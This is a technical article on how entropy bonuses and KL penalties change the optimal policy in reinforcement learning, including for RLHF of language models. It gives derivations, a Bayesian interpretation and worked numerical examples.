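# Entropy and KL regularization as deliberate changes to the optimal policy

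## Rewards, policies and the two penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Many of its algorithms maximize reward combined with another term. Some add an entropy bonus for randomness in the choice of action. Others subtract a penalty that grows as the program's behaviour moves away from a reference behaviour, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Engineers add these terms when training robots, game-playing programs and large language models, often to encourage exploration or keep training stable. The behaviour that maximizes reward with either term included generally differs from the behaviour that maximizes reward alone, and more data will not remove this difference while the extra term keeps its weight.

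### Why plain reward has a deterministic optimum

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent, meaning the program that acts, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state, and stochastic otherwise. The return is the sum of rewards along one run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Averaging over the randomness of both the policy and the environment gives the expected return:

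J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

In the simplest case, the policy makes a single choice. Much language-model training fits this case, with the prompt as the state, the whole response as the action, and one reward at the end. Expected return is then Σ_a π(a) r(a), a weighted average of the rewards, so it cannot exceed the largest reward. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, and a stochastic policy can equal it only by mixing actions that tie for the top reward. Suppose three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0. Always taking the first earns 1.0, and each percentage point of probability moved to the second lowers expected return by 0.001.

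When a problem has several steps, the same reasoning applies in each state, with the reward replaced by Q*(s, a), the best expected return obtainable after action a in state s. Choosing the action with the largest Q* in each state is optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the general result that an optimal deterministic policy exists for discounted problems. This result assumes that the agent sees the full state. A robot that cannot tell two rooms apart, for example, may do better by randomizing.

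In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that a language model maximizes plain expected reward by producing only the highest-scoring text, or only the texts that tie for first place. They call this distribution collapse. Perfect exploration would not prevent it, they argue, because the optimum itself is degenerate. A perfect reward function would not prevent it either, because people do not want a model that can write only one thing, even the best thing. They cite reports of falling fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. The argument is weaker where a prompt has one best answer, which they concede for translation and summarization, though they add that the full distribution still carries useful information about the model's uncertainty.

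### Entropy, KL divergence and the two objectives

Entropy measures how spread out a policy is. It is minus the expected log probability of the action taken:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

A deterministic policy has zero entropy. Among policies over k actions, the uniform one has the largest entropy, log k. Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

KL divergence compares two distributions. It is the expected value, under the first, of the log ratio between them:

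KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero only when p and q agree, and infinite if p gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under q.

Take a policy that chooses the first of two actions with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and compare it with an even split:

H(0.9, 0.1) = −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats

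KL((0.9, 0.1)‖(0.5, 0.5)) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because exchanging the arguments changes its value: the divergence of the even split from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.511 nats. The reference policy, π_ref, is the one from which a KL penalty measures departure. In language-model work it is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), and the forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π). In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes how engineers estimate the reverse KL: they sample responses from the policy in training, score each under both models and average the difference in log probability. Because the average runs over the policy's own samples, the penalty is large when the policy produces responses that the reference would rarely produce.

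The two regularized objectives follow directly. The entropy-regularized objective is

J_H(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + β H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

and the KL-regularized objective is

J_KL(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − β KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t)) ) ]

The weight β, also written α, τ or λ, is called the temperature. As β approaches zero, both objectives approach plain expected return. The regularized optimum, π*, is the policy that maximizes a regularized objective.

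Even a tiny entropy bonus makes the optimal policy stochastic when there is more than one action. Suppose a deterministic policy takes the best action, which earns Δ more than the second best. Moving a small probability ε to the second action reduces expected reward by εΔ. It also raises the entropy from zero to at least ε log(1/ε), which adds at least βε log(1/ε) to the objective. The gain exceeds the loss when log(1/ε) > Δ/β. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, any shift below about 0.00005 improves the objective. *Will it Blend?* (2018) gives a two-state example in which one action leads to the goal and the other does not. In this example, the best policy takes the wrong action some of the time for every positive β.

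The example in *Will it Blend?* uses a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and for a single choice from a fixed set that amounts to an entropy bonus. Let u be the uniform policy over k actions, so that u(a) = 1/k. Then

KL(π‖u) = Σ_a π(a) log π(a) + Σ_a π(a) log k = log k − H(π)

The worked numbers agree, since log 2 is 0.693 and 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Subtracting β KL(π‖u) from the reward is therefore the same as adding βH(π) and subtracting the constant β log k. The constant shifts every policy's score equally, so the two objectives have the same optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives that optimum in closed form, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Over several steps, the equivalence can fail if the agent's behavior affects the number of available actions or the number of steps, because the subtracted total then varies between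 policies.

With any other reference policy the two terms pull in different directions. Expanding the KL penalty for a single choice gives

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ r + β log π_ref(a) ] + β H(π)

A KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a second reward, β log π_ref(a), that favours actions that are likely under the reference policy. If π_ref is (0.9, 0.1) and both actions earn the same reward, the KL-regularized optimum is (0.9, 0.1), while an entropy bonus alone gives (0.5, 0.5). The difference is large for text, because sampling word strings uniformly produces gibberish, while sampling from a pretrained language model produces mostly readable prose.

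### Objective bias and estimator bias

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes regularization as introducing an error, because the new optimal policy may not be optimal for the original reward. The size of the error is the reward of the best policy minus the reward of the regularized optimal policy, not counting the bonus. This error is an example of objective bias, the part of the gap from the reward maximizer that would remain with unlimited data and exact optimization.

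Estimator bias is a systematic error in a computed gradient or value, relative to the objective the engineer meant to optimize. It can arise when a neural network estimates a state's value inaccurately, or when the data come from an outdated copy of the policy. Objective bias is the difference from the reward-maximizing policy that would remain even if training maximized the objective as written exactly.

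Suppose two answers have rewards 1 and 0. A trainer who maximizes plain reward from a handful of samples may settle on the wrong answer, but more samples will correct the mistake. If the trainer adds an entropy bonus with β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the right answer with probability 0.88, so more samples bring the learned policy's probability closer to 0.88 rather than 1.

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* computed shortest paths on a graph by solving a KL-penalized control problem. No learning was involved, and the graph was fully known and the solution exact. With a cost of 1 per step, the computed path lengths were still too large, though nearly proportional to the true ones, because they included the KL cost of steering. Raising the cost per step to 50 made the KL penalty comparatively negligible, and the lengths matched the true ones after rounding down.

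A single algorithm can have both an objective bias and an estimator bias. Many implementations add a small entropy bonus to the loss that trains the policy but leave entropy out of the value function, the estimate of future return. Liu, Gu and Liu (2020), in *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization*, derive the gradient of the full entropy-regularized objective and find that it differs from this common shortcut in whether the value function includes entropy. The shortcut counts entropy in the present state but ignores how the present action affects entropy later on. This omission biases the estimator relative to the entropy-regularized objective, however much data the trainer collects. The bonus also biases the objective relative to plain reward, because it still keeps the policy from becoming deterministic. When there is only one choice to make, the omission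 makes no difference because there is no later state.

"Bias" here is a statistical term, not a criticism. Korbak and colleagues divide fine-tuning a language model into defining a target distribution and approximating it, and objective bias belongs to the first task. An engineer may want this bias, depending on why the extra term is there. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) gives several reasons for an entropy term: a stochastic policy explores and can cope with unexpected situations, and the term smooths the objective, making it easier to optimize. Exploration and smoothness matter during training, while coping with unexpected situations matters once the finished policy is in use.

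If the regularization term is needed only during training, it can be temporary. The engineer can anneal β, lowering it as training proceeds so that the regularized optimum approaches a reward-maximizing policy. *Parameterized MDPs and Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2020), for example, starts from stochastic policies of maximum entropy and uses algorithms that make the policy converge to a deterministic one. If the finished policy should stay stochastic, for instance by dividing its probability evenly among equally good actions as Liu and colleagues describe, the term has to stay in the objective. A bonus held at constant weight until the last update changes what the final policy does, even if it was added for exploration.

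### Where the two penalties came from

The exponential form of the optimum entered control theory as a way to make hard problems solvable. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, Kappen (2005) studied how to steer systems subject to random noise. If the penalty on control in each direction is inversely proportional to the noise there, a logarithmic change of variables makes the equation for the optimal value function linear. The noise, which is part of the environment, then acts as a temperature. In his example a particle must pass through one of two slits, and the best controller steers between them until late, then commits to one. Todorov reached related results independently, starting from an explicit penalty. His controller changes a system's transition probabilities, and the penalty is the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities.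 Ziebart's group used entropy to describe human behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred the preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records, using a model in which a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) extended the method to environments with random outcomes in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Replacing the softened maximum in their recursion with an ordinary one gives value iteration, the classical algorithm for optimal control. In 2018 Haarnoja and colleagues brought the entropy-regularized objective to deep neural networks with soft actor-critic.

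In language generation, the reference policy became a pretrained model. Jaques and colleagues fine-tuned sequence generators under a KL penalty in 2017 and called the method KL control. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to language models with a reward learned from human preferences. Lambert recounts that they also adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target. This approach became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which of two texts a person prefers, and the language model then maximizes that model's score minus the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues established its standard form in 2022. Dymetman judges that the language-model literature largely rediscovered the control theorists' results on its own, though the name "KL control" suggests that the two fields were never entirely separate.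 The penalty has since become less common. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it in 2026 to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

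## The optimal policy for a single choice

Suppose a policy makes one choice from a finite set of actions, with a known reward r(a) for each action a and a reference policy π_ref. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref) is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)

The optimal probability of each action is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by the total over all actions so that the probabilities add up to one. This total is called the normalizer, Z, and for a language model it is different for each prompt. Physicists call the resulting distribution the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. When the reference is uniform, the KL penalty amounts to an entropy bonus, and machine-learning researchers call the distribution the softmax.

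### Derivation with a Lagrange multiplier

The unknowns are the probabilities π(a), which must add up to one. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles this constraint by adding a term λ(Σ_a π(a) − 1) to the objective and looking for the point where all the derivatives are zero. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on training models of images and text to adapt how much they reason, writes out the steps. The extended objective is

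Σ_a π(a) [ r(a) − β log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) ] + λ( Σ_a π(a) − 1 )

Setting its derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

r(a) − β log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) − β + λ = 0

and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) · exp((λ − β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every action, and it equals 1/Z because the probabilities must add up to one. The normalizer Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over actions sampled from the reference. For text, nobody can list every possible response to compute Z exactly, but anyone with the reference model can estimate it from samples.

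The objective is strictly concave, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the penalty curves the objective downwards everywhere. A point where the derivative is zero is therefore a maximum, not a minimum. As π(a) falls towards zero, the derivative grows without limit, so the optimal policy gives positive probability to every action that the reference allows, and negative probabilities cannot arise.

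### The cost of any other policy

The same result follows without calculus. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β log( π*(a)/π_ref(a) ) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective J(π) makes the reference policy cancel:

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) [ β log( π*(a)/π_ref(a) ) + β log Z − β log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) ]

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π* is the unique maximizer. The maximum value is β log Z, the soft value. Dymetman derives the result this way and stresses that it needs only these two properties of KL divergence. Z must also be finite. A finite set of actions or an upper bound on the reward guarantees this, but an unbounded reward can make Z infinite.

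The identity also gives the loss from using any other policy:

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states this as a standard fact for language models. A policy that always takes action a falls short of the optimum by β log(1/π*(a)), so always taking the highest-reward action is suboptimal under the regularized objective whenever π* gives that action a probability below one. If a neural network cannot represent π* exactly, the best policy it can represent under this objective is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), which is generally not the one with the highest expected reward.

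*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses the same shortfall to measure how fast a program learns unknown rewards in a repeated choice. This measure, the regularized regret, is the sum of J(π*) − J(π_t) over all rounds t. The paper notes that an algorithm can have low regularized regret without being optimal on ordinary regret, which compares its reward with that of the best action. Once a learner has converged on π* at a fixed β, its regularized regret stops growing, but its expected reward still falls short of the best action's by the same amount in every round.

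The equation for r(a) has another use, since some methods fit it directly to data on human preferences and skip reinforcement learning.

### Consequences of the formula

Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β), so the optimal policy does not change and the soft value rises by c. With a language model, the constant can differ between prompts, because the policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt.

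Multiplying all rewards and β by the same number also leaves π* unchanged, because π* depends only on the ratio r/β. A value such as β = 0.1 therefore means little without the scale of the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, this β allows π* to differ greatly from the reference. If the same rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 0.01, the largest value of exp(r/β) is exp(0.1), or about 1.1, and π* stays close to the reference.

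If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the optimal policy does too at every β, however large the action's reward, because the KL penalty would otherwise be infinite. A language model normally gives every string some positive probability, so strict exclusion is rare, but the probability can be so small that the effect is much the same.

For two actions a and b, dividing one probability by the other removes Z. Taking logarithms then gives the log-odds rule:

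log( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

The other actions do not appear in this equation. If a is less likely than b under the reference, it needs a reward advantage of β log(π_ref(b)/π_ref(a)) to become equally likely under the optimal policy. For an action 1,000 times less likely, this is 6.9β. Two actions with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, which affects how varied a trained language model's correct answers are.

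Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, call (r(a) − r(b))/β the sharpness factor. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.001, the factor is 1000, and the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of a over b by e^1000, about 2 × 10^434. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with sharpness factors of 5000, 2000 and 200. Accuracy levelled off earlier with larger factors, while smaller factors slowed learning and lowered accuracy at the end of the run.

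The optimal policies can hardly explain the difference between these runs. Even a factor of 200 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nearly 10^87, so all three optima are correct almost every time on any problem the reference model sometimes solves. The difference more plausibly comes from the path the optimizer took. Jia and colleagues caution that practical algorithms normalize and clip the learning signal and may not reach the ideal optimum.

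As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every action and π* approaches the reference. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the actions with the highest reward among those with nonzero reference probability. If several actions tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities, as Jia and colleagues note. With reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 1, 0.5 and 1, the limit is (6/7, 0, 1/7). At β = 0 exactly, every mixture of the tied actions is optimal, but for any β > 0 the optimal policy is unique.

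Some training objectives contain both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. Let β_K be the weight of the penalty and β_H the weight of the bonus. Collecting the terms as in the single-penalty case gives an optimum proportional to

π_ref(a)^(β_K/(β_K + β_H)) · exp( r(a)/(β_K + β_H) )

The exponent on the reference lies between 0 and 1, so the entropy bonus flattens the reference policy before the reward tilts it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) studies the broader family of "tempered and tilted" distributions, in which the exponent on the reference and the strength of the reward can be set separately.

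### A worked example

Let the reference policy be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the rewards (0, 0.5, 1), so that the reference prefers the actions in the opposite order to their rewards. At β = 0.5 the three weights are

0.6 × e^0 = 0.600

0.3 × e^1 = 0.815

0.1 × e^2 = 0.739

They add up to Z = 2.154, and dividing each by Z gives (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). The table shows how the optimum changes with β.

| β | Optimal policy | Expected reward | KL(π*‖π_ref) | Soft value |
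|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0.44, 0.36, 0.20) | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | (0.0003, 0.020, 0.980) | 0.99 | 2.18 | 0.77 |
| approaching 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.30 | 1 |

At β = 1 the most probable action is still the first, which earns no reward. The third action starts one-sixth as likely as the first and earns 1 more, so by the log-odds rule the two become equally likely when 1/β = log 6, or β ≈ 0.56.

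As 1/β increases, the second action's probability rises and then falls. The logarithm of an action's probability changes with 1/β at a rate equal to r(a) minus the expected reward under π*, so an action gains probability only while its reward is above the expected reward. The second action earns 0.5, and the expected reward passes 0.5 at β = 0.56, where the action's probability peaks at 0.38. A mediocre action can thus become more likely as the penalty weakens to a moderate level, then almost disappear as it weakens further.

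The identity shows how much a policy's score under the regularized objective can depend on β. The reward-maximizing policy always takes the third action, earning a reward of 1 with a KL divergence of log 10 = 2.30 from the reference. At β = 1 it scores 1 − 2.30 = −1.30, while the optimum scores 0.31 and the unchanged reference scores 0.25. By this measure, maximizing reward is much worse than not training. At β = 0.1 the reward maximizer scores 0.770, almost the same as the optimum's 0.772.

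### Right-or-wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let q be the probability that the reference policy answers a particular prompt correctly. The correct answers have a total weight of q exp(1/β) in the formula for π*, and the wrong answers have a total weight of 1 − q. Writing p* for the success rate of the optimal policy, the odds of success are

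p*/(1 − p*) = exp(1/β) · q/(1 − q)

With logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and its inverse σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), this becomes

p* = σ( logit(q) + 1/β )

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the formula by splitting the KL penalty into parts. One part compares the success rates p and q as if they were the biases of two coins. The other parts compare how the two policies spread their probability within the set of correct answers and within the set of wrong ones. Changing those distributions brings no reward, so the optimal policy leaves them as they are in the reference. Only the success rate is then unknown, and setting one derivative to zero gives its optimal value, p*. The paper also proves that when q is strictly between 0 and 1, p* lies strictly between q and 1 and falls as β rises.

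Suppose the reference answers correctly once in 100 attempts. The optimal policy's success rate is 0.027 at β = 1, 0.60 at β = 0.2 and 0.995 at β = 0.1. If the reference is right once in a million attempts, the optimal policy's success rate at β = 0.1 is only 0.02. The same β can therefore give a success rate near 1 on one prompt and near 0 on another, even with unlimited training data and exact optimization.

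The success rate passes one half when the reference's odds of success equal exp(−1/β). At β = 0.1 these odds are about 1 to 22,000. Solving the formula for β gives the weight that permits any chosen success rate p:

β = 1 / ( logit(p) − logit(q) )

Raising the success rate from one in 100 to 99 percent requires β = 0.109, and raising it from one in a million to 99 percent requires β = 0.054. Halving β is enough to offset a reference success rate that is 10,000 times lower, because β depends on q only through a logarithm. At β = 0.001, the smallest weight in the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the penalty has a negligible effect on the optimal success rate for any prompt that the reference has a realistic chance of solving. If a model trained with such a small penalty still fails on those prompts, the failure has another cause, such as never having sampled a correct answer.

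These numbers depend on the direction of the KL divergence. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also solves the problem for the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), and obtains

p* = ( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βq ) ) / 2

With a forward KL penalty at β = 0.1, the optimal policy's success rate is about 0.90 whether the reference is right once in 100 attempts or once in a million. The reverse KL heavily penalizes raising the probability of a rare correct answer. The forward KL instead penalizes a policy for giving low probability to answers the reference often produces, which here are wrong. When the reference's success rate q is tiny, the forward penalty is close to −β log(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. Maximizing p + β log(1 − p) gives p = 1 − β for any β below 1. The forward penalty therefore makes a rare correct answer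 much easier to promote, but it keeps the success rate near 0.90 even when the reference is right once in 100 attempts, where the reverse penalty allows 0.995.

### The optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). Korbak and colleagues observe that π* has the same form, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

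Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no event, "optimality", and assumes that a text x produces it with probability exp(r(x)). Since no probability can exceed one, the rewards must be zero or negative. This restriction is mild, because subtracting the largest reward from all of them leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If r(x) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimal policy at β = 1 is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. By the earlier identity, the KL-regularized objective at β = 1 equals the log probability of the event minus KL(π‖π*), so it is a lower bound on that log probability. Statisticians call maximizing such a bound variational inference.

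Other values of β raise the likelihood to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5 the likelihood is squared, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive, and at β = 0.1 it is raised to the tenth power, as if ten had. If two texts are equally likely under the reference and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being inoffensive, the odds in favour of the first are 1.5 to 1 at β = 1 and about 58 to 1 at β = 0.1.

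The same reading makes the success-rate formula easier to understand. Subtracting 1 from a right-or-wrong reward gives 0 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. A correct answer then always produces the evidence, while a wrong one produces it with probability exp(−1/β). The evidence is like a positive result from a medical test that never misses the disease and has a false-positive rate of exp(−1/β). At β = 0.1, that rate is about 1 in 22,000. If only one answer in a million is correct, about 45 wrong answers produce the evidence for every correct one, so the posterior probability of being correct is about 0.02.

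Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to explain why a language model that maximizes reward alone collapses onto its highest-scoring texts. Lowering β towards zero is like making the evidence infinitely strong, so the prior only excludes impossible texts and divides probability among ties. At any positive β, the prior still contributes the original model's fluency and variety. They also argue that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that the usual method succeeds because it minimizes the divergence from the target, not because it maximizes reward.

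Recent practice complicates this argument, since Lambert lists several successful recipes without a KL penalty. These recipes weaken the claim that the penalty is necessary in practice, because stopping early can also preserve much of the original distribution. They do not refute the mathematics, because a model can stop training long before it reaches the optimum of its objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) justifies using the closed form for methods without an explicit penalty by noting that training starts from the base model and rarely runs to convergence, so the policy usually stays close to that model.

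If π* is a posterior, training is only one way to sample from it. Korbak and colleagues point to rejection sampling, which draws texts from the original model and discards the unacceptable ones. To sample from π* exactly without changing the model's weights, one can draw an action from the reference and keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the largest reward. In the worked example, this keeps about half of the draws at β = 1 and a tenth at β = 0.1. For a long text, the acceptance rate can be far too low to be practical, which is one reason to train a model instead.

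### What the Bayesian reading leaves open

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the strength of the evidence follows from a model of how the evidence arose. With a KL penalty, the engineer chooses that strength by setting β. Korbak and colleagues set β = 1 in their derivation and note that any other value can be absorbed by rescaling the reward. The engineer must still choose that scale, and they concede that the Bayesian view so far offers little guidance on such settings. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak contrasts this with generative distributional control, in which the engineer first writes down a target distribution and then trains the model to match it. In RLHF the target is implicit and changes with β.

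It is also not always clear why a reward should count as the logarithm of a likelihood. It is clear when the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. For a reward model trained on human comparisons, the interpretation is only partly justified. The difference between two scores usually estimates the log odds that a person prefers one text to the other, but preferring a text is not the same as judging it optimal. A reward of 1 for passing a software test has no natural interpretation as a log probability. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the result a generalized Bayes update, terms that do not imply a probability model behind the reward.

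Korbak and colleagues present their account as a derivation of the KL penalty from first principles, but it assumes the exponential likelihood. A different likelihood would give a different target distribution. They mention one alternative, a filter that removes every text containing a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL also changes the form of the optimum, to π_ref(a) · β/(c − r(a)), where c is a constant larger than every reward. The exponential form and the reverse KL penalty each follow from the other, but Bayes' rule alone does not require either.

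Korbak and colleagues also list an observation that their account does not explain. Bai and colleagues found that during RLHF training, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The closed form gives a partial explanation. Suppose that rewards of texts from the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The optimal policy then raises the expected reward by s²/β, at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

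increase in expected reward = s √( 2 KL(π*‖π_ref) )

For other reward distributions, the relation holds approximately while π* stays close to the reference. The relation describes optimal policies at different values of β, but Bai and colleagues observed a single model as it trained. The closed form does not guarantee that a model passes through those optima during training.

Korbak distinguishes the mathematical result that the optimum of RLHF is a posterior from a broader claim about trained models. This claim, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" that Hubinger and colleagues discussed in 2023, is that the policies RLHF produces in practice are best understood as the original model conditioned on evidence. The closed form proves the result about the optimum, but only experiments on trained models can test the hypothesis.

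## Optimal policies over several steps

When a policy makes several choices in a row, an early action affects later rewards and penalties. The exponential formula for a single choice still describes the optimum in each state, but its reward term must include these later rewards and penalties as well as the immediate reward.

### The soft Bellman equations

Suppose every episode ends after T steps. At step T nothing follows, so each state poses a single-choice problem. Its optimum is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, and the best regularized return from state s is the soft value V(s) = β log Z. One step earlier, taking action a in state s brings the reward r(s, a) and then, on average, the discounted soft value of the next state s′. Call this total Q(s, a). The policy in state s must maximize

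Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a) − β KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s))

This is the single-choice problem again, with Q in place of the reward. Working backwards to the first step in the same way gives the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = exp(V(s)/β)

The ordinary Bellman equation of optimal control has a maximum over actions in the second line, and the softened version approaches it as β approaches zero. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the equations by this backward induction for an entropy bonus, where the sum has no π_ref. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) states the KL version for a language model that reasons in steps. If episodes have no last step, one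 can still solve the equations with a discount factor below 1, by starting from any guess for V and substituting repeatedly until V converges.

Since V includes later penalties, so does Q. Suppose action a leads to a state where one move earns 1 and all others earn 0, and the reference makes the winning move 1 percent of the time. Action b leads to a certain reward of 0.7. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the winning move 99.6 percent of the time after a, so a leads to almost the full reward. But the KL penalty for this is 0.456, so the soft value after a is only 0.54. If the reference chooses a and b equally often, the penalty at the second step makes the optimal policy choose b 83 percent of the time at the first, even though a leads to more reward.

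The cost of using another policy also carries over from the single-choice case. It is now a sum over the steps:

J(π*) − J(π) = β E_π[ Σ_t γ^t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π*(·|s_t)) ]

The average runs over the states that π visits, so a departure from π* in a state that π never reaches adds nothing to the shortfall from the regularized optimum. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for unknown environments. Its total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The bound is proportional to 1/β, so it becomes looser as the objective approaches plain reward.

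For a single choice, adding a constant to every reward for the same prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Over several steps, adding f(s) − γ E[f(s′)] to the reward, for any function f of the state, also leaves it unchanged, because this raises the value of every action in state s by f(s). *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under an entropy bonus, the rewards compatible with a given optimal policy differ only by a term of this form.

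This freedom matters for methods that fit β log(π/π_ref) directly to human preferences. When a person compares two complete responses to one prompt, the unknown constant β log Z is the same for both and cancels. Kim and colleagues point out that this cancellation fails when the choices are tokens or reasoning steps, because two unfinished pieces of reasoning stop in different states, and the values of those states need not be equal.

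### Tokens and whole responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One can treat the whole response as a single action, or treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. In plain text generation, the two treatments have the same optimum because the next state is the old text with the new token added.

To see this, let the only reward be R(x, y), which arrives when response y to prompt x is complete, and set γ = 1. The value of a token is then the soft value of the text it produces, so the optimal probability of each token is

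π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (V(s′) − V(s))/β )

Multiplying these probabilities along the response makes every intermediate soft value cancel. Only the last value, R(x, y), and the first, V(x), remain:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( (R(x, y) − V(x))/β )

This is the response-level formula, with Z = exp(V(x)/β). The penalties also agree because the KL divergence between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

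The response-level and token-level calculations agree in a small example where each response has two tokens, each a or b, and all four responses are equally likely under the reference. The rewards are 1 for aa, 0 for ab, and 0.5 each for ba and bb. At β = 0.5, the response-level formula gives aa a probability of 0.534. At the token level, the soft value is 0.717 after a first token a and 0.5 after b. The optimal policy therefore chooses a as the first token with probability 0.607, and then a as the second token with probability 0.881. The product of these probabilities, before rounding, is also 0.534.

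The agreement depends on using soft values. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) develops a method for training language-model agents in which an older copy of the model both generates the data and serves as the reference. One version sets a target for each token from its advantage, which is the expected reward after the token minus the expected reward before it. Both expectations assume that the older copy writes the rest.

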